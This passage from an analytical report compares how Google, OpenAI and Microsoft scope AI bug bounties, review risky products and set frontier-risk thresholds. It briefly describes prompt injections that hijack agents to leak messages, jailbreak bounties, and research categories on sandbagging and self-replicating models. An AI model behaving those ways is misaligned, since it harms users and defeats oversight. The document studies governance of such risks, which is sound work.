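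As of April 2026, Red Hat, a company that distributes open-source software and AI models, separates security vulnerabilities from safety issues more sharply. It rates security vulnerabilities in its models on a four-point scale, with the same distinction between attacks that need the victim's help and those that don't. It uses "AI safety" for unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's documented purpose and doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. It associates these issues with harmful content and does not classify them as security vulnerabilities.

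### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google began rewarding reports about generative AI in October 2023, as part of an existing programme for abuse of its products. It received more than 140 reports in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to its other bounties. It excluded jailbreaks, prompts that make a model produce what its rules forbid.

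- A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it, so staff find it hard to judge what harm it does to users.
- Staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are really the same, which makes it hard to pay only the first reporter.
- A model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, so preventing all of them may be infeasible.

Google conceded that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers kept asking the company to include them. It planned to give some researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to find an objective way to judge their impact.

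In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. The programme still excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google told researchers that a reward programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asked them to use the feedback tools inside its products.

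Google's exclusion of prompt injection is narrow. Google still pays for attacks that leak a victim's sensitive information or change their account, including those carried out by prompt injection. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered injections that changed a victim's account without the victim noticing, but excluded jailbreaks in a researcher's own session.

*How we're securing the AI frontier*, by Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), gives a further reason for relying on in-product feedback. Such feedback records details, such as the user's context and the model version, that safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and then change it through long-term training of the whole model.

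Reports of bad behaviour can be hard to reproduce because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and closely related models can differ in subtle ways. Google's bounty staff sometimes couldn't reproduce the behaviour even with a clear video of it. When they failed, they couldn't know whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour happened about once in every hundred attempts.

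Google has since changed some of its other bounties. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that by early October 2026 Google had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. In its general programme, Google will automatically publish reports submitted on or after December 1, 2026 that earn $10,000 or more. This should help outsiders see how Google applies its rules to reports it has accepted and paid for, but a researcher whose report about biased answers falls out of scope will learn little from it.

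### OpenAI's safety and security programmes

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to report model safety issues through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In March 2026 the company partly changed course and opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability.

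OpenAI's safety and security teams triage reports together and move them between their two programmes, depending on scope and which team is responsible (OpenAI, 2026). A report sent to the wrong programme can therefore still reach the right team. This is sensible, but the referrals run only between two teams that look for faults. OpenAI describes no similar route to the people who decide what ChatGPT should say to a suicidal teenager.

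The safety programme mainly covers agents that act for users, for example by browsing websites or sending messages. It accepts reports of attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, if the hijacking works at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of some other harmful actions by agents, leaks of its proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions.

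The 50% threshold keeps staff from investigating behaviour they may never see again, but it measures only reliability, and the danger also depends on how many agents encounter an attack. A hidden instruction that hijacks one agent in ten would miss the threshold, yet an attacker who placed it on a page that 10,000 agents read could expect about 1,000 successes.

OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope, including those that only make a model rude or produce information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may make exceptions when a researcher finds a flaw with a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition in effect limits exceptions to problems suited to technical handling. OpenAI might therefore accept a flaw that has a simple fix but reject a more harmful one that has no obvious fix.

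OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through private programmes. In 2026 it made its temporary bounty on biological risks ongoing and doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its predefined biosafety challenge. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI also raised payments for security bugs in November 2026. This increase, which applies to the security programme, rewards researchers for more serious findings and for reports that reliably demonstrate the fault. The March rules still set the boundary between a payable safety problem and a general jailbreak.

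### Three reports under three sets of rules

The table applies each company's published rules to three invented reports. The first describes an email with a hidden instruction that makes an AI assistant send the user's private messages to an attacker. The second describes a chatbot that rates the same CV lower when the applicant's name suggests a particular ethnic group. The third describes a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user to hurt themselves. For Google, the table assumes that the assistant is one of the company's flagship products.

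| Report | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that steals private messages | Security vulnerability: Critical if the user need not do anything, Important if they must click | In scope as a leak of sensitive data, with a base reward of up to $15,000 | In scope for the safety programme if it works at least half the time, and may move to the security programme |
| Biased hiring answer | Content-related issue under fairness, either in or out of scope, with no severity | In-product feedback, with no bounty | Outside the listed categories, but possibly an exception if it leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix |
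| Answer that encourages self-harm | Content-related issue under self-harm, either in or out of scope, with no severity | In-product feedback, with no bounty | Outside the listed categories, but possibly an exception on the same conditions |

All three companies know how to handle the stolen messages because someone has taken another person's data, the researcher can demonstrate the theft, and engineers can test whether a fix prevents it.

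The biased hiring answer is much harder to report through a feedback button. One low score proves little, because the model might have given any applicant that score. A researcher would need to submit many pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and compare the results. The evidence is the whole set of comparisons, but in-product feedback normally concerns a particular exchange. Google's argument about metadata is persuasive for a single bad reply, but less so for a pattern that appears only across hundreds of replies.

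In-product feedback is better suited to the self-harm answer. A single conversation may be enough to show what went wrong, and the model version and earlier messages could help explain it. The company still needs a way to quickly separate that report from complaints about bad recipes and wrong dates.

Both content reports are also mixed concerns. Engineers may be able to remove the effect of an applicant's name, but someone must decide what counts as a fair hiring answer when applicants have had different opportunities. Engineers may also be able to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, but someone must still decide how often it should recommend outside help. None of the three sets of rules requires the person doing triage to record these decisions as a separate task.

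### What other companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the rules of 264 companies that sell AI products, from the largest model developers to makers of data-analysis tools. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their rules. Paid bounties were more common, at 40%, but many of the companies offering them said nothing specific about AI in those bounties.

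They also counted how often companies that mentioned a type of AI problem placed it in or out of scope. Problems that fit the traditional definition of a vulnerability were the most likely to be in scope.

| Type of problem | In scope | Total mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 8 |
| Copying a model by extracting it | 9 | 10 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 |
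| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 11 |
| Hallucination, meaning false statements by a model | 1 | 7 |

The numbers are small and cover only the rules that mention each problem. The row for harmful or insecure output also seems to combine two problems, since "insecure output" in security work often means output that can make another program run an attacker's code. The figure of 10 out of 22 may therefore overstate how willing companies are to accept reports of hateful or self-harm content.

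Published rules can also understate what a company will accept. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, had no AI-specific rules but had fixed a fault that let attackers run code through prompt injection. A company may accept an AI report under its general rules without saying so publicly, but a researcher can't know that before doing the work.

To explain why they excluded problems, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said that others couldn't reproduce the problem reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch it. Skyscanner, a travel company, described some issues as "acceptable behavior" from large language models. GitHub, which hosts software projects, accepted some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability.

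Some of these reasons are purely technical. Whether staff can reproduce a problem is a question of fact, even if it takes many attempts to find out. But "acceptable" and "trade-off" describe value choices, because someone has weighed a risk to users against the usefulness of the product. Once that judgement becomes a scope rule, the person doing triage can reject a report without revisiting the judgement. This can be reasonable for a model that occasionally gives a poor restaurant recommendation. It becomes an ethical-as-technical error if nobody with authority made the original choice, or if the people who made it never considered the reported harm.

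Piao and colleagues compared these rules with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports and submissions. They say they also used 260 academic articles, but their description of the method gives 359 papers from four security conferences. Academic security researchers, like the companies, concentrated on technical attacks such as model theft, while public incidents more often involved discrimination, toxic content and misinformation.

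Piao and colleagues report that 41% of public incidents concern content in one passage and 47% in another, though they describe this as most incidents. Only 5% of companies treated content issues as in scope for vulnerability reports. The gap is probably real, but the incident data may exaggerate it, because journalists can easily see a chatbot make a racist remark, while a company may fix a data leak before anyone hears about it.

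### Whether a bounty is the wrong tool

The companies have good reason not to pay for every harmful answer researchers find. If someone finds a prompt that produces hateful text, changing a few words may produce another that also works. Paying for both would reward researchers for variations on one weakness, and fixing the first might not prevent the second. AI tools can now generate those variations with little effort. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that duplicate reports to its general bounty programme are at 15 times their 2023 level and that the average report is three times its former length. Reviewers who spend their day on duplicates have less time for urgent reports, such as one about a suicidal teenager.

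Companies can also argue that security staff are the wrong people to judge content. Piao and colleagues compare AI to spell-checkers. Nobody expects the makers of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. On this view, AI has mainly raised people's expectations about preventing harm and has not created a new kind of security bug. The higher expectations are reasonable because a chatbot, unlike a spell-checker, can write the abusive letter itself, but that doesn't make the security team the best group to decide what a chatbot may write.

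Google's point that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session is a less convincing reason to exclude all content problems. It makes sense when the user is trying to make the model misbehave, as most people who write jailbreaks are. But a rule based on whose session is affected can't distinguish that case from one where a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to hurt themselves, because that harm also occurs in the user's own session, even though the user is the victim.

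A company can also run a bounty for problems that are hard to fix completely. Piao and colleagues took their title from Google's statement that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", which they present as a reason for excluding content problems. In Google's rules, however, the statement introduced a programme that paid for reports of abuse. The programme would pay for a report of a technique that let someone flood Google Maps with fake reviews undetected, but not for a report that a particular restaurant's reviews looked fake. Google was explaining why it might keep a useful feature and add protections to it, whereas it would normally just repair a security bug.

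Google set those payments by combining the probability of an attack with its impact, which included privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users. So a company can grade problems that don't fit the traditional definition of a vulnerability. Grading them requires judgement, but so does deciding which content reports to investigate.

A company can pay outside researchers to find content problems if it first makes the value choice itself and then gives them a clear test to meet. For its biology bounty, OpenAI decided which biological information its models should withhold, then set a fixed challenge that a jailbreak must defeat. It could do something similar for self-harm by specifying conversations in which a chatbot must never encourage a user to hurt themselves. The approach would work less well for deciding how often to urge someone to seek help, since the psychiatrists in Jafari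 and colleagues' study disagreed about what a good reply looked like.

Some researchers want a wider reporting system instead of more bounties. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, propose accepting reports of any "flaw", which they define as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". They would adapt coordinated disclosure to these flaws and add a process for deciding whether a report is valid. The developer would describe the model's purpose and limits in a *model card*, a standard document about a model, so that people could check its behaviour against that description.

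Cattell and colleagues' definition is almost the same as Red Hat's description of an AI safety issue, but they use it to set out what a new process should accept, while Red Hat uses it to explain what its security team does not count as a vulnerability. Both can be right, because a biased hiring answer can fall outside the security team's work and still need a proper channel, a person responsible for it and a decision.

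Cattell and colleagues recognise that AI models make mistakes even when they work well. A single spam email that gets past a filter is usually not worth reporting, because everyone expects a few to get through. An easy way to evade the filter is much more useful to know about. Some failures are serious enough to matter even once, while others matter only when they form a pattern across a large and fair sample. A reporting process for AI therefore has to handle both a single conversation about self-harm and a pattern across hundreds of CV comparisons.

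Cattell and colleagues also acknowledge that ethical reports are hard to judge. A researcher may test an unrepresentative sample and accuse a fair model of bias. A developer may reject a valid report by claiming that the model's error rate is within normal limits, using data that nobody outside the company can check. Adjudication could help with both problems, but someone would have to pay for it, and the adjudicators would need access to enough of the developer's data to reach a sound decision. The large number of AI-generated reports has made adjudication more expensive since Cattell and colleagues proposed it.

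A greater weakness is that the definition of a flaw depends on what the developer intended. If a company deliberately designs its chatbot to stop mentioning outside help after one refusal, that behaviour is neither unexpected nor outside its intended scope, so it might not count as a "flaw" even if a researcher has strong evidence that it puts suicidal people at risk. The same problem arises if a model card is vague about fairness, because the researcher has no clear promise to compare the results with. Flaw disclosure would catch more faults than a security bounty does, but it could still miss a company's deliberate, harmful value choices.

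A company can handle content reports properly without paying for them. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track trends in safety problems through dedicated reporting channels and usage monitoring, but don't ask them to make such reports eligible for bounties. They also want outside researchers to have enough data to study the harm. Of the rules compared here, Microsoft's come closest to a workable arrangement, because its security centre accepts many content reports alongside security ones. Microsoft could improve on this by publishing an order of urgency for content reports and accepting reports about behaviour it intended.

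## How companies sort planned products and model releases

Companies can find some problems before a product is released. At that stage, the team that built the product usually knows it best, but that team also wants to release it. Companies therefore write rules that determine which plans need extra review and who does the review. Microsoft applies such rules to everything from office software to image generators. OpenAI has a separate set for its models' most dangerous abilities.

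### Microsoft's routing questions

Microsoft's product teams follow an internal rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard, which the company recently rebuilt. Some requirements apply to every AI product, and others only in certain scenarios, such as when a product acts as an agent or holds emotionally sensitive conversations. Teams must first "know" their technology, which means identifying the abilities and uses that need extra assessment.

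Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company sorts planned generative AI releases. An employee answers a few "fact-based questions" about the release, and an automatic system sends the team the requirements that match the answers. Microsoft says this helps non-experts understand their product's risks and keeps the requirements in proportion to the launch.

Asking for facts in a questionnaire is a sensible response to ethical fading. An employee who would never think of a memory feature as an ethical matter can still answer correctly that the product remembers its users. Dennis Gioia's routine for recalls at Ford had no step for ethics. A questionnaire can add one without relying on anyone to notice the need for it.

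Deciding which facts matter is still a value choice. If the people who wrote the rules never considered loneliness, a product that worsened it might never reach a reviewer, even if every team answered truthfully. Microsoft's report doesn't list the questions, so readers can't check for such gaps.

Teams may also give wrong answers, perhaps because they are optimistic about their own product. Microsoft has added quality checks to make sure assessments suit the release, but it doesn't say who does the checking or how many cases they re-examine.

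Teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week, and about 30% of them related to agents. No committee could properly discuss 48 cases a week, so some automatic sorting is probably unavoidable.

### The three Sensitive Use triggers

Some products need a closer look from Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The company calls these *Sensitive Uses*, and a product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any one of the following:

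- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a safety alert system in a factory might
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights, as cameras with computer vision might if they discouraged people from assembling in public

These triggers depend on what could happen to people, so a product can qualify even if it works as designed. Software that ranks patients for treatment would need a review even if its rankings were perfectly accurate. In that respect, the triggers are broader than Microsoft's AI bug bar, which attributes harmful content to malfunctions or malicious use.

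The triggers also require more judgement than the routing questions. A team can check whether a product stores conversations, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an injury is "significant" or a misuse "foreseeable". Microsoft says it is turning these criteria, along with legal definitions of high-risk AI, into concrete policies that teams can apply consistently.

The Sensitive Uses team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, and more than 450 of them, roughly a quarter, arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of the recent cases involved agents or other autonomous features. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and of those, nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services. These figures don't show what share of the 2,500 generative AI products were sensitive, because Sensitive Uses can include other kinds of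 AI and Microsoft doesn't report how many products went through both reviews.

For some uses, Microsoft decides what is acceptable before any team submits a plan. Its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* also lists "restricted uses", which carry specific limits on development or deployment, and "unsupported uses". The Office of Responsible AI defines the restricted uses and updates them periodically. A reviewer then only has to check whether a plan falls under a restriction, which is much easier than deciding afresh whether the use is acceptable.

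New technology may raise questions that no policy covers. In 2025 Microsoft started an Emerging Technologies programme to examine abilities such as long-term memory and operating a computer as an agent. Its staff give product teams early guidance based on the company's general AI principles, and that guidance can later become part of the Standard. Microsoft can therefore update its sorting rules before something goes wrong. However, the newest products depend most heavily on the judgement of a few advisers, who have no detailed rules to apply.

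### What the reviews produce

Microsoft's published case studies suggest that a review can begin with an ethical question and end with a list of mostly technical risks. Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. Microsoft says the agent qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its "agentic capabilities", which isn't one of the three triggers. Reviewers may have reasoned that an office agent could affect someone's career, but Microsoft doesn't say so.

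The main risks they identified were jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy. The developers tested for these and added protections. Cowork now needs the user's approval before it sends or changes content, unless the original instructions already gave permission.

Cowork also refuses to evaluate the performance of individual employees. This is a value choice, since many managers would presumably want it to. It favours the employees, who aren't the ones giving Cowork instructions. Microsoft mentions the refusal among the product's guardrails but doesn't say who made the decision or what arguments they considered.

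The Sensitive Use review of Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records and data from wearable devices, followed a similar pattern. The team worried that the chatbot might answer without credible sources or without asking for details it needed. A user with calf pain, for example, might not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries took part in evaluations alongside members of the public. These were good responses to real faults, but the case study has much less on questions that better answers can't settle, such as how far a company should encourage people to take their symptoms to a chatbot.

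Microsoft explained a value choice more openly in its account of an image generator, MAI-Image-1. Testers found that the model sometimes added children to pictures when the prompt hadn't asked for them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter more sensitive, which also blocked some harmless pictures, and accepted this because the risks to children were serious. Microsoft recorded both the drawback and its reason for accepting it, although an engineer could have changed the filter's sensitivity without telling anyone.

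### Who decides at Microsoft

Each product group has responsible AI champions, employees who help their colleagues apply the Standard. They work with leaders in their division, who support the corporate vice presidents on Microsoft's Responsible AI Council. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Council and hold quarterly oversight meetings. Responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board.

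A difficult value choice could therefore go from an engineer up to Microsoft's president. However, Microsoft doesn't explain which disagreements must go up this chain, or what happens if a product team rejects the advice of the Office of Responsible AI. The company describes the office's role in Sensitive Use reviews mainly as giving guidance. It is firmer about the most dangerous models. In its OECD entry, it promises to pause their development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

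Microsoft's account of its reviews also includes no figures for how often the automatic system sent a product to the wrong requirements, how often a review changed a product, or how often reviewers turned one down. The published total of 450 reviews doesn't show whether they made products safer. The case studies describe changes, but Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and all the products in them reached users.

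Microsoft claimed in an earlier report, covered in Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. If Microsoft published a yearly count of refusals and the trigger for each, it would show a great deal about whether its reviews affect which projects go ahead, without revealing much about customers.

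### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

Developers of the most capable models, known as *frontier models*, also have to decide which dangers deserve a formal threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has promised to add particular safeguards or stop. A danger without a threshold may still get attention, but those promises don't cover it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for putting a risk on its list:

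- **Plausible:** someone can identify how the AI's ability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost, using tools such as those available in 2021.
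- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development.

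Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also examines the safeguards. It can then recommend release, more testing, or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

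The April 2025 framework remains in use, although OpenAI intends to change it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that would build on the framework. In September, OpenAI used the framework's existing thresholds in *Path to Astra* to classify Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

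### Why the criteria favour technical concerns

OpenAI has reasonable grounds for wanting to measure a risk before setting a threshold for it. The company needs to know when a model has become dangerous enough to require safeguards, and it releases models so often that it relies on automated tests to keep up. It also wants the most serious risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. A vague threshold also wouldn't restrain anybody, because staff who wanted to release a model could always argue that it hadn't reached the threshold.

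But technical concerns meet the criterion more easily than concerns that consist mainly of a value choice. A test can show whether a model helps a novice plan a biological attack, but people have to agree on how much emotional dependence on a chatbot is too much before anyone can test for it.

OpenAI created *Research Categories* for some risks that it can't yet measure well. These are abilities that don't meet all five criteria but could contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI promised to work on better tests for them. One is *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than in real use. Another is a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help.

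OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and didn't make it a Research Category. The company said that the risks didn't fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It continued to ban the use of its products for political manipulation, investigate influence campaigns and study how its models affect people's emotional well-being.

OpenAI may not have excluded persuasion for being hard to measure. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, argues that the only technical explanation is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. That seems likely, since the old framework graded persuasion risk by level, so OpenAI must have thought it could measure something. The essay also objects more broadly that the framework applies only to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. The requirement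 that harm be instantaneous or irremediable probably excludes more ethical concerns than the requirement that it be measurable, because many social harms build up slowly and leave time for a remedy, even if nobody is obliged to provide one.

Even the risks that qualify involve value choices. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and although tests can estimate how much risk remains, people must judge whether that amount is acceptable. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Some people would say that a competitor's recklessness never justifies lowering one's own standards, but OpenAI has at least published its position in advance,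 when it is easier to debate.

### OpenAI's reviews between training and release

A review just before release comes too late for dangers that begin during testing, as the Hugging Face break-in did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model can move from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI relies on most |
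|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers who train and test it | Isolation from the internet, and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | Increasingly, the model's own alignment and controls on the system around it |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI | Alignment and system controls, with monitoring in most settings |

A model at the second stage has no outside users but could still do a lot of damage. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the announcement, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure.

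At each stage, reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. The Safety Advisory Group may review their conclusions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. OpenAI says it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

The company also wants developers to put their reasoning in writing earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning only if they have structured safety documents for it. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because each more capable model can behave in ways that are hard to predict.

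Some concerns are too urgent to wait for a review. OpenAI's August announcement described automated monitors that watch for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule includes a sensible value choice, since it accepts some lost research time to reduce the danger when nobody is sure what has happened. OpenAI made that choice in advance so that engineers don't have to make it during an incident.

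A little evidence suggests that OpenAI's board committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to models and had often asked for more information. Two delays show that the committee can do more than give advice, but not whether it catches most problems.

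All of these reviews are better suited to an agent that might escape than to a chatbot that people might become too attached to. Isolation and monitoring protect outsiders from a model's unauthorised actions, but a companion chatbot may make its users lonelier without ever taking an unauthorised action.

### How Anthropic and Google test their models

Frontier developers borrow from each other's rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria. This spreads good ideas quickly, but if one company's rules leave out a concern, several other companies' rules may leave it out too.

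In the newspaper article *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reports that Google DeepMind assesses content safety and advanced capabilities separately. This division resembles the one in company rules for outside reports, which separate harmful answers from dangerous abilities. Kumari adds that specialists also try to break the safeguards by hand. The article compares how companies test their models, but not who can stop a release.

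Kumari also describes a paper that Anthropic published on November 13, 2026, about the weaknesses of current tests. A chatbot that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals but could leave a person in distress without support. Anthropic recommends simulated conversations in which another AI plays the user and reacts to each answer. It also suggests involving psychologists and other specialists to help define a good response.

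Better tests of this kind could let developers measure more concerns against a threshold. But tests alone won't produce agreement, because specialists can disagree as much as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did.

### An assistant for lonely people

Suppose a company plans an assistant for people who live alone. The assistant remembers what they tell it, asks about their relatives by name and is available all night. The memory works, the data is secure, and early users like the product.

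At Microsoft, the team would answer the routing questions first. The product's long-term memory, open-ended conversations and intended users are all facts that the team could report accurately. The next step would be to apply the Sensitive Use triggers:

| Trigger | Does the assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| Legal status or life opportunities | Probably not, unless somebody uses its memories to make decisions about the user |
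| Significant physical or psychological injury | Probably, because some users may become dependent on it or turn to it in a crisis |
| Human rights | Possibly, because it would hold an intimate record of a person's life |

The second trigger should be enough, because it includes foreseeable harm, and it is easy to foresee that some lonely users will be at risk of suicide. A product manager might still object that feeling attached to a chatbot isn't an "injury", and Fearnley and Habli's work on concept creep shows why people could honestly disagree. Microsoft has also published a case study in which a team took memory capabilities through a Sensitive Use review.

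The assistant would also fall under Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation across sessions. The policy requires techniques to prevent the AI from behaving like a human and sets boundaries to help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with stronger protections for young people. Engineers could test whether the assistant claims to have missed the user, or whether a deleted memory is really gone. But testing wouldn't resolve the main difficulty, which is that people would buy the product for emotional closeness. Someone with authority would have to decide how much closeness to allow and whether to sell the product at all.

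Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the same concern would probably fail to qualify for a threshold:

| Criterion | Does emotional dependence meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes for harm to individuals, but harder to show for thousands of deaths or grave injuries |
| Measurable | Partly, since developers can test how a companion behaves more easily than what months of use do to a person |
| Severe | Only if the grave injuries or deaths reached the thousands |
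| Net new | Doubtful, because people could already grow attached to chatbots in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably not, because dependence grows gradually and the company could change the product |

The second row could change soon, because Microsoft has added tests of AI companionship to its internal benchmarks and is working with outside groups on shared ways to measure psychological and social risks. Even with a perfect test, the concern would still not meet the condition in the last row.

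OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit new laws. It covers catastrophic risks under California's SB 53 and systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. Emotional dependence probably isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the harm would have to come from a single incident and dependence develops separately in each user.

OpenAI could still catch the problem through its research on emotional well-being or its rules for model behavior. It might then change or drop the assistant, but its Preparedness Framework would not require it to do either.

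## When an ethical problem is handled as a technical one

A company that can measure something like emotional dependence can still handle an ethical problem as a technical one, because its staff may treat the measure as the whole problem. Engineers improve the number, and the company closes the case without anyone in authority considering what the number leaves out.

### How a measure takes the place of a value

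The error usually develops gradually. Someone starts with a value, such as giving extra medical care to the people who need it most. Software can't use "need" directly, so a developer picks a quantity to stand in for it. The team then works on improving that quantity, which can be difficult and useful work, and considers the problem solved when it reaches its target. But by picking the quantity, the developer has also decided who gets the extra care, perhaps without meaning to.

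*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a case that Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered in 2019. American health providers used a tool on roughly 200 million people a year to predict who would need extra care. The tool used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of how sick they would be. But Black patients generally spent less because they faced more barriers to getting care. They made up 17.7% of the patients the tool selected for extra help, and correcting the bias would have raised their share to 46.5%.

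An engineer could have made those cost predictions more accurate every year without noticing anything wrong. Cost probably seemed like a reasonable thing to predict, since sick people tend to cost more to treat. But using it meant that people who had struggled to get care in the past would get less of it in future, a policy that probably no one would defend openly.

The same thing could happen with the suicidal user from the chatbot tests. If a company measured only whether its chatbot mentioned outside help at least once, the chatbot would get a perfect score even if it dropped the subject as soon as the user declined, and the company could close the concern.

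*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls this way of closing a case *rhetorical closure*, a term from the sociology of technology. The people working on a problem describe it as solved and move on. They can do this by redefining the problem to fit a solution they already have. This doesn't require anyone to lie, and ethical fading makes the redefinition easier to miss.

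Treating an ethical problem as a technical one also changes who has a say in it. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that when AI researchers present social problems as technically tractable, they claim authority over public questions. If a dispute about fairness becomes a dispute about error rates, the people who understand error rates will probably settle it, and the defendants or patients affected will have little influence.

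### The five abstraction traps

Computer scientists use *abstraction* to describe a system by its inputs and outputs while ignoring everything else. They couldn't build large programs without it. But Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts and employers, not of the software they use. A team that ignores the institution therefore leaves out much of what it needs to judge whether the result is fair. The researchers describe five traps that teams can fall into.

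| Trap | What the team fails to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Consider the whole system that has to be fair | A developer guarantees that a risk score limits racial disparities, but judges follow the score only some of the time |
| Portability | Check whether a tool built for one setting suits another | A team takes a definition of fairness from hiring software and uses it in a court, where a false alarm can keep someone in jail |
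| Formalism | Recognise that a formula can't capture everything people mean by fairness | An employer calls its hiring software fair because it passes a numerical test, without asking whether a less discriminatory method would work as well |
| Ripple effect | Anticipate how people will change their behaviour or values in response | Judges who see a score for dangerousness give less weight to rehabilitation |
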